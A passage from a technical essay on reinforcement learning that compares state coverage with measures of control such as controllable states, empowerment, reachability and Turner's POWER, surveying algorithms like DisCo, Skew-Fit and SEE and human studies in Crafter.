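For a 90% success rate within 50 steps, this comes to about 56 steps. Gajane and colleagues use an inequality of the same form in their algorithm to decide from the share of failed attempts whether the agent has learned to reach a state quickly enough.

A state can be easier to control than states closer to the start. Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where the first move takes the agent to one of several intermediate states at random, and all of them lead to the same final state. Suppose there are eight intermediate states, each one step from the final state. The agent always reaches the final state in exactly two steps. To reach a particular intermediate state, it has to keep resetting until it happens to land there, which takes 15 steps on average. With L = 3, the final state is therefore controllable, but none of the intermediate states are.

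### Building the set outwards

Routes of this kind make it hard to find all of S_L. The agent may have to learn what to do in a huge number of states it can't reach on purpose before it discovers that they lead to one it can. Lim and Auer proved that the number of exploration steps can be exponential in L or in the number of L-controllable states.

They therefore ask for a smaller set, the *incrementally controllable* states. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, showed how to construct it in layers:

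1. Start with a set K that contains only s₀.
2. Find every state that the agent can reach within L steps on average by a policy that resets whenever it is outside K, unless it has arrived.
3. Make these states the new K.
4. Repeat until K stops growing.

On the ring with L = 25, the first round adds the two neighbours of the start, and each later round adds one state on either side. After 25 rounds, K contains 51 states and stops growing. In the courtyard example with L = 3, K only ever contains the starting state, because the rooms are too hard to reach individually. With L = 15, the first round adds the rooms and the second adds the courtyard. K can therefore omit some states that the agent could control, although every state it does contain is controllable.

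Working outwards also makes the combination lock easy. Once the agent has learned to reach a state, it can go there, try an action, and check whether it advances. Trying both actions in all 20 states takes at most 2(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 steps, whereas random actions take about 2.1 million steps to reach the top once. An algorithm that doesn't assume the lock is deterministic has to repeat each test, but it still avoids guessing 20 actions in a row.

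DisCo, the algorithm by Tarbouriech and colleagues, estimates the transition probabilities as it expands K. It uses its existing policies to return to each state in K and samples every action there many times. It considers a newly seen state only if some state in K leads to it with a probability of roughly 1/L or more, because the agent would need too many attempts to reach the others. For each remaining candidate, it computes the shortest route consistent with the data. If the shortest of these routes takes at most L steps, DisCo adds that candidate to K. Otherwise, it stops expanding K and recomputes all the policies, since later additions may have opened shorter routes to earlier states.

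Every state in the final K has a policy that reaches it, so the size of K measures control as well as coverage. Tarbouriech and colleagues contrast this with maximum-entropy exploration, which may visit states at the intended frequencies without learning to reach any particular state effectively.

### What later work added

Later papers reduced the amount of exploration needed and used a stricter definition of success. In the table, S is the number of incrementally controllable states, A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted relative error. Γ is the largest number of these states that can come next after a single action. The bounds leave out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

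| Algorithm | Exploration steps | Permitted average arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore (2012) | L³SA/ε³ | L(1 + ε) |
| DisCo (2020) | L³SΓA/ε² | shortest time + εL |
| VALAE (2022) | LSA/ε², with S counted out to 2L | shortest time + εL |
| LAE (2023) | LSΓA/ε² | shortest time × (1 + ε) |
| LAE with an extra assumption | LSA/ε² | shortest time × (1 + ε) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | LSA/ε² | L(1 + ε) |

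The bounds in the last column differ greatly for nearby states. Suppose L is 50, ε is 0.1, and a state is two steps away. UcbExplore may return a policy that takes up to 55 steps on average to reach it, DisCo up to 7, and LAE up to 2.2. The strictest standard excludes the agent that always goes clockwise, because it takes 99 steps to reach its anticlockwise neighbour.

Cai, Ma and Du (2022) proved the lower bound in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* and designed VALAE, which nearly matches it when the number of controllable states grows polynomially with L. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of states within 2L can be exponentially larger than the number within L(1 + ε), and in such environments the bound for their algorithm, LAE, is better than VALAE's. They also assume that the layers of the construction are clearly distinguishable.

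Papers differ on the 2012 bound in the first line of the table. Gajane and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of UcbExplore, report it as proportional to S, as do Tarbouriech and colleagues. Cai and colleagues report S², and Chen and colleagues add a factor of Γ. In the version that Gajane and Tarbouriech report, the bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of L²/ε, which is 25,000 for L = 50 and ε = 0.1.

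Gajane and colleagues instead showed how to turn almost any reward-based learning algorithm into one that explores in this way. Each candidate state becomes a task in which every step before reaching that state gives a reward of −1. The drawback of this generality is a weaker bound, which grows with S³, A² and 1/ε⁴ for one standard learner.

These results are mostly theoretical. Tarbouriech and colleagues compared DisCo with UcbExplore on a small chain with L = 4.5, averaging over 50 runs and leaving out the logarithms and constants that the proofs require. DisCo identified the controllable states sooner at all three error levels they tried, and its lead grew as the permitted error shrank.

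### From success rates to bits

Most experiments report how often an agent reached its goal rather than its average arrival time. Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a lower bound, in bits, on the agent's control, which can be compared with empowerment.

Suppose an experimenter draws a goal Z from N equally likely states, the agent starts from a fixed state, and S′ is its state after a fixed number of steps. The agent fails with probability e, averaged over goals. Someone who sees only S′ now has to work out which goal the agent had. We can divide what they don't know into two parts. They don't know whether the agent succeeded, which is worth at most h(e) bits. If it succeeded, the goal is simply S′, and if it failed, the goal is one of N − 1 others, which is worth at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Therefore

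H(Z|S′) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1),

and subtracting this from the log₂ N bits in the choice of goal gives

I(Z;S′) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

The right-hand side is the formula for the eight-target agent with N in place of eight. That agent's control equaled this minimum because its misses were spread evenly over the other targets, which is the least informative way to miss.

| Success rate with 100 equally likely goals | Control, at least |
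|---|---|
| 100% | 6.64 bits |
| 99% | 6.50 bits |
| 90% | 5.51 bits |
| 50% | 2.33 bits |
| 30% | 1.12 bits |
| 10% | 0.21 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits |

The last row gives the success rate of an agent that ignores the request. Its chances of ending in each of the 100 states add up to at most 1, whatever it does and however noisy its environment is, so its average success rate over 100 equally likely goals is at most 1%. Goal tests therefore have a baseline that can be calculated in advance, whereas a coverage baseline requires measuring how random actions perform in each new environment.

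The inequality gives only a minimum for control, so the agent may have more control than its success rate suggests. If it always ends one place clockwise of the requested state, its success rate is zero, but the request determines the outcome and the control is 6.64 bits. A user who noticed the pattern could get any state by asking for the one just counterclockwise of it.

Very different agents can also have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent reaches 30 of the 100 goals every time and goes to the same state outside the 100 for all the others. Another reaches each goal 30% of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other goals at random. Both have a success rate of 30%. If requests are equally likely, the first exercises 2.35 bits of control and the second 1.12. If "reliable" means 90% in a single attempt, the first has reliable control over 30 states and the second over none.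 Success rates for individual goals would distinguish the two.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of goals. A rate of 90% over five equally likely goals implies about 1.65 bits, and any rate on a single goal implies zero bits because there is only one goal to choose.

The conversion fails if the experimenter counts an attempt as successful whenever the agent passes through the goal. In about 99% of 10,000-step episodes, the coin-tossing agent on the ring visits even the opposite state at least once, so it would pass this test for every goal without using the request. Ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal doesn't help, because then the experimenter's stopping rule, not the agent, makes the final state match the request. The test should require the agent either to be at the goal at a fixed time or to decide for itself when to stop.

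### Finding a state and returning to it

Several learning systems treat finding new states and returning to them as separate problems. The earliest well-known example is Go-Explore (2019), which Tarbouriech and colleagues compare with their own method. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, chooses a promising one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. The first version assumed a deterministic world and a simulator that could restore any earlier state. When the simulator restores a state, its entry in the archive shows only that the agent has been there, and the size of the archive measures coverage.

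Go-Explore therefore had a second phase, in which it trained a policy to reproduce the best routes it had found, despite random disturbances in the game. This required closed-loop behaviour, because the policy had to correct for disturbances as they occurred. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where points are rare, the trained policies averaged over 43,000 points. A revised version of the system, published in 2021, could also train policies to return to archived states during exploration, so it no longer had to rely on the simulator for this.

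Skew-Fit (2019) combines the two problems in one objective. If G is the agent's goal and S the state it reaches, the program maximises

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The first term rewards a varied set of goals, and the second penalises outcomes that leave the goal uncertain. An agent therefore gains nothing by setting itself many goals and reaching none, or by always reaching the same one. To keep the goals varied, Skew-Fit trains a model of the states visited so far, gives rare states extra weight, and draws new goals from the model. For the four-cell room's shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, weighting each state by 1 over the square root of its share gives new shares of about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, and raises the entropy of the goals from 1.75 to 1.94 bits. Repeating this moves the goals towards an even spread over the states the agent can reach. A physical robot using Skew-Fit also learned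 to open a door from camera images without a hand-written reward.

LEXA (2021) trains separate policies for exploring and for reaching goals. The explorer looks for situations that a learned world model can't yet predict, and the achiever learns to reach states the agent has already seen, given as images. Both train mostly on trajectories generated by the world model. The researchers then tested the achiever on new goal images without further training, using 40 goals across four domains of robot movement and manipulation. The score therefore measures how well the achiever reaches states on request, and the explorer's coverage affects it only by helping the achiever do so.

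Bastankhah and colleagues study SGCRL, a method that collects all its data with a single goal. They count an episode as successful if the agent reaches that goal at any point. A high success rate is good evidence that the agent can reach that one state, but it implies zero bits of choice among goals. If goals were instead drawn uniformly from 121 cells, and the agent were at the requested cell at a fixed time in 98% of attempts, the result would imply at least 6.6 bits.

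## Control that shows little coverage

The random walk on the ring visits every state, but nobody can send it to a particular one. Conversely, an agent sometimes has many options but visits only a few states.

Suppose an agent starts in the corner of an open grid of 21 by 21 cells. At each step it can wait or move to a neighbouring cell. From the corner it can reach any of 66 cells in ten steps, so its ten-step empowerment there is 6.04 bits. From the central cell it can reach 221 cells, which gives 7.79 bits, the highest value on the grid. If the agent's reward at each step is the empowerment of its current cell, and it plans far enough ahead, it walks to the centre in 20 steps and stays there. After 1,000 time points it has visited 21 of the 441 cells. Its state entropy is 0.23 bits, compared with 8.78 for even coverage, although it can reach any of 221 cells from the centre within ten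 steps.

### Skills as a way of measuring a place

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents on this principle in environments too large for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Their method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains a set of skills together with a separate *seeking policy*, which looks for states where the skills have the most varied results. Training repeats these steps:

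1. The seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode and stops in some state s₀.
2. The program draws a skill label z at random, and the agent follows that skill for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to work out the label from an earlier and a later state of the run.
4. The skill's reward is log₂[q(z)/p(z)], where q(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and p(z) is the label's probability before the run. Skills therefore learn to lead to recognisably different states.
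5. For each state that the seeking policy visits, the program estimates what eight randomly drawn skills would earn from there. The average is the seeking policy's reward.

For example, if four skills lead from the middle of a room to its four corners, a good classifier can identify each skill with certainty, and each earns log₂(1/¼) = 2 bits. In a dead end where all four skills finish in the same place, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the reward is zero. With accurate value estimates, the average reward can't exceed the skills' effective empowerment, because an imperfect classifier only loses information. The average reward is therefore also a lower bound on potential empowerment. In practice, neural networks estimate these values, so neither bound is guaranteed.

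In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that the states with the highest potential empowerment are central in the following sense. Suppose a forecaster must give one probability distribution for the agent's future state without knowing which behaviour the agent will choose, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case error, measured in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That error equals the potential empowerment of the starting state. A central state need not be in the physical middle. In one of their grid worlds, the agent first fetches a key that opens other areas, then goes to the middle of the space. In another, with a longer horizon, potential empowerment is highest at a doorway.

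### Agents that take up a position

Ji and colleagues tested SEE with a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, in a closed arena with a ball, and with a robot gripper and three blocks. When the classifier received all 42 variables of the arena, the seeking policy moved Ant to the central region and kept it there, while the skills spread out from that point. When the classifier received only the ball's position, the seeking policy moved Ant to the ball, and the skills kicked the ball in different directions. The gripper moved behind the blocks and stayed there, and its skills then knocked the blocks around.

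They measured how far the agent was from the centre, the ball or the nearest block when the seeking policy stopped, and how far the robot, ball or blocks moved during the next 300 steps. They also counted the distinct cells visited during training, but for SEE they counted only the skill phase. The skills covered nearly all of the arena's 576 cells, so the agent did have many places it could reach from the centre. They give no such count for the seeking policy, so its low coverage can be seen only in its paths.

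The two baselines, VIM and LatentGCE, estimate open-loop empowerment and train a policy to increase it. Ant barely moved with either baseline and didn't reach the centre. With LatentGCE, the agent sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where empowerment should be low. The results are averages over five training runs for SEE and LatentGCE and three for VIM. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the baselines' code because complete versions weren't public. Their versions reproduced the published behaviour on two simple problems, so a coding error is a less likely explanation for the poor results.

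They also removed parts of SEE and ran each variant three times. When skills no longer started where the seeking policy stopped, that policy didn't reliably reach the centre or the blocks. A more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates for Ant but worse behaviour. In the version with the ball, this classifier reduced the cells covered from 539 to 280, and the skills hardly moved the ball. A high empowerment estimate is therefore poor evidence of control unless someone checks what the skills do.

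The most open-ended test used a fast version of Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets enemies. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode without a reward for them. Ji and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic exploration method "with the same training". Whether the training was the same is hard to check, because they give one billion steps in the text but two billion in the settings. SEE also used 0.9 extra simulated steps per budgeted step to train its classifier. In selected episodes, the agents built shelters out of plants and crafting tables and avoided or killed enemies. An agent rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

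### Switches, notebooks and a television with a remote control

An agent can also have a lot of control over something trivial. Belikov warns that an agent seeking empowerment might become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to operate and has predictable effects. A switch with 1,024 settings gives the agent 10 bits of empowerment in a single step.

The television in the maze becomes a trap of this kind if the agent can choose the picture with a remote control. Suppose there are again 100 ordinary cells and 900 pictures. Over a long horizon, the agent can choose among 1,000 outcomes, so its empowerment is 9.97 bits, compared with 6.66 when the pictures are random. Over a single step, its empowerment is at least 9.81 bits in front of the screen, but only 2.32 in an ordinary cell where it can wait or move to any of four neighbours. An agent with a short-horizon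 seeking policy therefore goes to the television and stays. It never needs to change the channel, because its reward depends on what it could do, so its coverage can be even lower than that of an agent that watches static.

Writing offers still more bits of control. If Belikov's robot with the notebook can write any k symbols from an alphabet of K, it has k log₂ K bits of control over the page. Writing eleven arbitrary letters gives almost 52 bits, more than the roughly 49 bits an agent would have if it could go to any square metre of the Earth's surface. Two agents can also gain many bits of control by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each can predict how the other's reply depends on its own message.

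In continuous systems, an agent can have a lot of control while moving very little. If it can stop at any of 1,024 points within one millimetre and observes its position exactly, it has 10 bits of control over where it stops, compared with 4 bits for an agent that can enter any of 16 rooms. Ji and colleagues prove, in their work on geometry, that for any number of skills and any distance, however small, some environment allows that many distinguishable skills to stay within that distance of each other. If a later reward changes only gradually from place to place, all these skills earn almost the same reward.

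In one variant of SEE, the classifier overfitted to the skill's starting state. With all 42 variables of the Ant arena included, the mutual information was high, but the seeking policy hardly moved. The remedy is again a little random noise. In continuous tasks, Ji and colleagues add it to the states while training the classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for Ant and 0.01 for the blocks. The choice of noise level determines how large a difference between states must be to count.

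Belikov doubts that any change to the agent could solve the problem, since every reward based on information has the same problem. He proposes changing the environment instead. If each action uses energy, and a tired agent's movements become unreliable, the agent loses empowerment unless it leaves its toy to find food. But it can return to the toy after eating, so limiting its energy makes it travel sometimes but doesn't make the rest of its time useful. Other agents might disturb it, though Belikov notes that they might also divide up the toys and leave each other alone.

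### Deciding which variables count

A more direct reply is to measure control over only some of the variables. If f(S₊) is the chosen part of the future state S₊, the agent's score becomes

I(Z;f(S₊)|S₀ = s) ≤ I(Z;S₊|S₀ = s).

Leaving variables out can lower the figure but not raise it, because part of an outcome can't contain more information about the agent's choice than the whole outcome. If f leaves out the television picture, the switch setting and the page, control over them no longer adds to the figure.

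SEE restricts the classifier in this way, while the policies still receive everything they need to act. With the gripper, only the positions of the blocks count, so there is no gain from moving the arm alone. In Crafter, the classifier receives only the 12 items in the player's inventory. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would include skills that make the player less healthy. Survival still matters indirectly, since a dead player can't collect anything.

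Someone has to choose which variables the classifier sees, and that choice affects what the agent learns. In the arena, it determines whether the agent goes to the middle or to the ball. In Crafter, many achievements consist of collecting materials or making tools, so counting the inventory directs the agent towards much of what the score measures. The seven or eight achievements are therefore evidence about empowerment combined with a well-chosen set of variables. The choice is still much less specific than a reward, because it makes the ball's position matter without setting a target for it.

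In the work on geometry, Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment while its skills give almost no advantage on later tasks. This happens when the tasks depend on something the skills don't affect. For example, a cook who can write any sentence in a notebook has thousands of bits of control, but can't make dinner without being able to open the refrigerator.

Measures of coverage depend on the same judgement about which variables matter, as the noisy-TV experiments showed. Restricting the variables removes both trivial control and trivial coverage, so this dependence is a reason to state the variables, not to prefer one measure to the other.

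### Options that the agent has not discovered

One objection to using empowerment to guide a new agent is that the agent doesn't know its options until it has explored. Calculating empowerment requires the transition probabilities and a set of behaviours, and a new agent has neither. If it has never pulled a particular lever, it can't know that the lever opens a door, so it has no reason to go to the lever.

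Skill-based estimates make the problem worse because they measure only what the agent has already learned to do. A state where the agent has no useful skills gets a low score, so the seeking policy avoids it and the agent never practises there. LatentGCE has a related weakness because, as Ji and colleagues note, it relies on data covering enough action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high.

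SEE therefore includes a temporary incentive to explore. A proper estimate of information subtracts a term that compares the true label with other labels, but this term also discourages exploration. SEE leaves the term out for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. In Crafter, agents trained with the full term from the beginning unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents trained entirely without it unlocked more than nine, the most of any variant, but their scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. The schedule made little difference in the continuous environments, so whether agents need a separate incentive to explore depends on how hard the options are to find.

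The objection affects only whether an agent without broad experience can measure a state's potential empowerment or use it as a guide, not the empowerment itself.

### Adults, children and trained agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared entropy and empowerment in people and programs that played a slightly simplified version of Crafter. They recruited 24 adults and 51 children, but analysed data from only 26 of the children, all at least eight years old. The participants played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no visible score. The researchers trained three types of agent, each in 13 runs of one million steps: APT, which seeks state entropy; NovelD, which seeks novel regions; and an agent rewarded for achievements and health. A fourth agent acted at random.

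For the information measures, a state consisted of what the player was facing, what they carried, and any recent rise in their health, food, water or energy. The researchers left out movements, so their entropy measure reflects the variety of situations, not travel across the map. They estimated the one-step empowerment of each state from the player's own record and summed the results over all states. They based information gain on how often the player had already tried each action in each state.

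Adults reached higher entropy and empowerment than the children and all the agents. Among people, achievement-based scores rose with both measures but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues report that these correlations were significant at the 5% level but don't give coefficients in the text. APT had the lowest entropy of the three trained agents, although it was the one that sought it, perhaps because it measured entropy in a different representation of the states.

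In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising at a steady rate. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety might be the better guide early on, and control might be better once a player has seen most kinds of situation.

The two curves may differ in shape partly because of how the quantities are calculated. Entropy is a logarithm, while total empowerment is a sum over states. Suppose a player has 1.5 bits of control in every state and visits all states equally often. When the number of states grows from 100 to 200, entropy rises by 1 bit, from 6.64 to 7.64, but total empowerment doubles from 150 to 300 bits. Entropy would flatten and total empowerment would keep climbing even if the player's control in each state stayed the same.

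The estimate also depends on coverage within each state. Lidayan and colleagues treat the result of any untried action as uniformly random over all states. Suppose there are 100 states, and the five actions available in one of them lead with certainty to five different states. That state's true empowerment is 2.32 bits, but applying the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm under their rule gives a different figure until the player has tried all five actions.

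| Actions tried in this state | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 bits |
| 1 of 5 | 0.96 bits |
| 2 of 5 | 1.53 bits |
| 3 of 5 | 1.94 bits |
| 4 of 5 | 2.26 bits |
| 5 of 5 | 2.32 bits |

The rule can also overestimate empowerment. If all five actions have the same effect, the true empowerment is zero, but the estimate is 0.96 bits after one trial and stays there until the player has tried all five. An untried action looks random, so it seems to offer an alternative to the actions whose result the player knows. Lidayan and colleagues observe that most actions in Crafter have no effect, so the overestimate could matter there.

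They note that the measure reflects a player's *experienced* empowerment. That is reasonable to study, but part of the measure's correlation with entropy follows from how they calculated it. To separate that part from the rest, researchers could use the game's rules to calculate the true empowerment of the states that players visited, and compare players who had tried the same number of actions.

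### Choosing between variety and control

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same evidence. In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines change the size of stars. Each machine had three slots. In one machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the resulting star. Another always produced the same size, and the third produced a random size whichever slot the narrator used. Participants saw nine results from each machine, and the results stayed on the screen.

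They later chose one machine to keep for work, to "make new things", and one for play. The table also gives the entropy and empowerment of each machine, assuming that the slots and the random sizes are equally likely.

| Machine | Outcome entropy | Empowerment over size | Children, work / play | Adults, work / play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot sets the size | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 49% / 31% | 75% / 59% |
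| Always the same size | 0 bits | 0 bits | 31% / 34% | 18% / 21% |
| Random size | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 20% / 35% | 7% / 20% |

(The paper states only some of these percentages, and the others follow from its test statistics. They also show that the 66.7% printed for adults who kept the random machine for work should be 6.7%.)

The random machine and the one with meaningful slots produce the same variety of stars, so choosing the one with meaningful slots shows a preference for control. Both age groups clearly preferred it for work. For play, the random machine was more popular than for work in both groups, and the children showed no significant preference. Interest in uncontrolled variety therefore seems to depend on whether a person has something to make, though it could also reflect curiosity about a machine the participants hadn't yet worked out.

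In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried two machines themselves. On one, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness was random, and on the other it was the reverse. Each machine had nine possible combinations of size and brightness, or 3.17 bits of variety, and the choice of slot controlled 1.58 of those bits, so neither measure favors one machine. When asked which they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size. For brighter things, 71% and 88% chose the other one. The participants looked for control over the requested variable, and a total in bits doesn't show which variable is controlled.

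### What an agent has to try for itself

In the first study, Yiu and colleagues also asked participants to make an extra-small star, which they had not seen any machine produce. Each machine now had an extra-small slot that nobody had used. On the machine where slot size determined star size, 81% of the adults and 46% of the children chose that slot, compared with a chance level of one in three. The adults in particular could produce an outcome outside what they had observed because they had understood the rule.

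The coverage an agent needs to gain control therefore depends on how much it can infer. On the 21 by 21 grid, an agent that treats every cell as a separate problem has to try five actions in each of 441 cells, or 2,205 combinations, before it knows all its moves. An agent that assumes the moves work the same way everywhere can learn them in five trials, and then only has to find the walls. Both end up with 7.79 bits of ten-step empowerment at the centre.

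That shortcut fails on the combination lock, where the agent can test each state only by visiting it. Even there, visiting a state helps only if the agent tries an action whose effect in that state is unknown. Once the agent knows the combination, spreading its time more evenly over the 21 states raises its state entropy but teaches it nothing new about how to reach the top.

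## What coverage says about an agent's power

The variety of states an agent visits is an unreliable sign of its power, because an agent with many options may hardly move, while a passenger may be taken through every room without controlling anything. Researchers still use it as one, partly because it takes much less computation to estimate than empowerment. *AvE* (2020), a paper on machines that assist people, uses the diversity of final states as a stand-in for a person's empowerment. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), one agent helps another without knowing its goals by trying to maximise the other agent's "choice", which it estimates from the variety of states that agent can reach.

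Getting from a record of wide travel to a claim about power takes four premises:

1. The agent visits a wide range of states.
2. It can reach the states it visits.
3. It can reach them when it chooses.
4. The more states it can reach at will, the more power it has.

### Whether a visited state is still within reach

The first premise depends on what the observer counts as a state. In the maze with a noisy TV, most of the "cells" that PPO+RND visited were combinations of a floor position and a random number. An experimenter can exclude the random number by counting only the agent's position.

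The second premise is that what has happened can happen again. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two vases, either of which the agent can break. There are four states: both vases intact, only the left one intact, only the right one intact, and both broken.

| What the agent has done | States seen | States it can still be in later |
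|---|---|---|
| Broken nothing | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Broken one vase | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Broken both vases | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Here coverage rises as the agent loses options. In most experiments the agent can visit the earlier states again, but only because the experimenter returns it to its starting state after each episode. The premise holds if the agent can return on its own, either because it has a reset action, as in Lim and Auer's setting, or because it can undo every move.

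Noise weakens the premise further, since one visit shows only that the probability of reaching the state was above zero. Visit frequencies are more informative. If an agent ends 30% of a large number of episodes in some state, the policy it followed reaches that state about 30% of the time, and the best policy for reaching it must do at least as well. But these guaranteed rates add up to 1 over all the states. If the agent ends equally often in each of N states, the guaranteed rate for each is only 1/N, which is also the success rate of an agent that ignores which state it is asked to reach.

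### From variety to choice

The third premise treats variety as choice by changing the meaning of "can reach". In the second premise, the phrase means that a visit is possible, while in the third it means that the agent can bring the visit about. The tumbler could end up in any of the 16 rooms, but it cannot bring about a visit to any of them.

*AvE* gives the best defence of using variety anyway. It assumes that the noise is the same in every state and weak compared with the effect of the person's actions. Control equals outcome entropy minus the noise that remains once the action is known. If that noise is the same everywhere, variety ranks states correctly by control, even though it overstates the control in each. In a user study, assistants trained with this proxy significantly increased people's success. *AvE* leaves a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to later work.

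Variety and control can rank states in opposite orders when some states are noisier than others. For example, an agent might have four targets in one state and always hit the one it chooses, but have eight targets in another state and miss 7/8 of the time. If it chooses targets equally often, the first state has 2 bits of variety and 2 bits of control, while the second has 3 bits of variety and zero control. An assistant that chose states by their variety would lead the person to the second state, where their choices have no effect.

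### How soon the best policy arrives

A measure can also ask how quickly the agent could get to each state if it tried. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x;y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps until the agent first arrives at y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all policies. A certain arrival after one step scores γ, a certain arrival after two steps scores γ², and a state the agent never reaches scores zero. With γ = 1, reachability is the best policy's probability of ever arriving.

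*Relative reachability* compares the current state s with a baseline state b by averaging the losses over all states y:

d(s;b) = average of max(R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0).

With γ = 1, breaking one of the two vases scores 1/2 because two of the four states are no longer reachable. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to penalize agents that damage their surroundings while doing a task.

The table applies reachability to three versions of the 16-room building. It gives the average score of the 15 rooms the agent isn't in.

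| What moves the agent | State entropy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button for each room | 4 bits | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| A cart with a fixed route | 4 bits | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1 |
| A floor that throws it into a random room | 4 bits | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1 |

The scores differ because reachability allows a different policy for each state, whereas a visit count uses one run for all of them. In a single run, the agent can arrive in at most one new state per step, and an arrival at step t is worth γᵗ. The arrivals in one run therefore total at most γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. If the agent's choices have no effect, every policy produces the same runs, so the total over all other states can't exceed 9, however many states there are. The buttons give a total of 13.5, which is possible only because the agent can choose different rooms. State entropy has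 no such limit, since adding pictures to a noisy TV can always raise it.

Reachability doesn't remove noise completely. The cart and the random floor still score well above zero, although the agent has no influence in either. As γ approaches 1, the three buildings become indistinguishable, because the agent eventually reaches every room even on a random floor. Empowerment, by contrast, is zero on the cart and on the random floor at any horizon.

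Reachability results also depend on how reachability is estimated. Krakovna and colleagues based their estimates on the transitions the agent had encountered and assumed a deterministic environment, so an agent that had moved from one state to another once was treated as always able to do it again. This works in a deterministic grid world, but on the random floor it would count every state the agent reached by accident as fully reachable.

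Reachability has an advantage over empowerment when it matters which states the agent can reach. If an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another, its empowerment may not change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Relative reachability counts the lost states, and a designer can give more weight to the states people value.

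### Power as average attainable reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, and draw it at random from some distribution. For each R, the best policy collects a total discounted reward V*(s) from state s. Their measure, POWER, is

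POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. They subtract the current state's reward because the agent has no control over already being there. The factor in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards.

A one-step simplification shows how POWER compares with entropy and empowerment. The agent again has eight targets, but each outcome now has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows the rewards and aims at the best outcome. As before, it misses with probability e, and when it misses, it lands at random on one of the other seven.

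The highest of eight such rewards is 8/9 on average. All eight add up to 4 on average, so the other seven have an average of (4 − 8/9)/7 = 4/9. The agent's average reward is therefore

(1 − e) × 8/9 + e × 4/9 = (8/9)(1 − e/2).

| Chance of a miss, e | Outcome entropy, targets chosen equally often | Empowerment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 3 bits | 1.72 bits | 0.80 |
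| 7/8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |

At e = 7/8, the agent earns what it would get by picking a target blindly, so only the excess over 0.5 comes from choice. Misses at e = 0.2 remove 43% of the agent's empowerment but only 23% of this excess, because a miss still lands on an outcome worth 4/9 on average. (Above 7/8 the agent should aim at the worst outcome. At e = 1 it then earns 0.56, which fits its small positive empowerment there.)

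The full definition covers an unlimited future and allows other distributions of bounded rewards. If the agent stays forever wherever it lands, POWER equals the average reward in the table at every discount factor. If it can instead choose after each attempt either to aim again or to stay where it is without fail, POWER approaches 0.89 in all three rows as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent can keep trying until it lands on the best outcome.

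POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay where it arrives. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can go back and forth between two states. In one version it can stay in either state, and in the other it can stay only where it starts. An agent that alternates spends half its time in each state, so its state entropy is 1 bit in both versions. For uniform rewards and γ near 1, POWER is 2/3 if the agent can stay in either state and 7/12 if it can stay only where it starts. In a dead end with only one state, POWER is 1/2.

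The definition assumes that the agent finds the best policy for any reward, so it can overstate what a real agent can do. Turner and colleagues point out that one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each reward.

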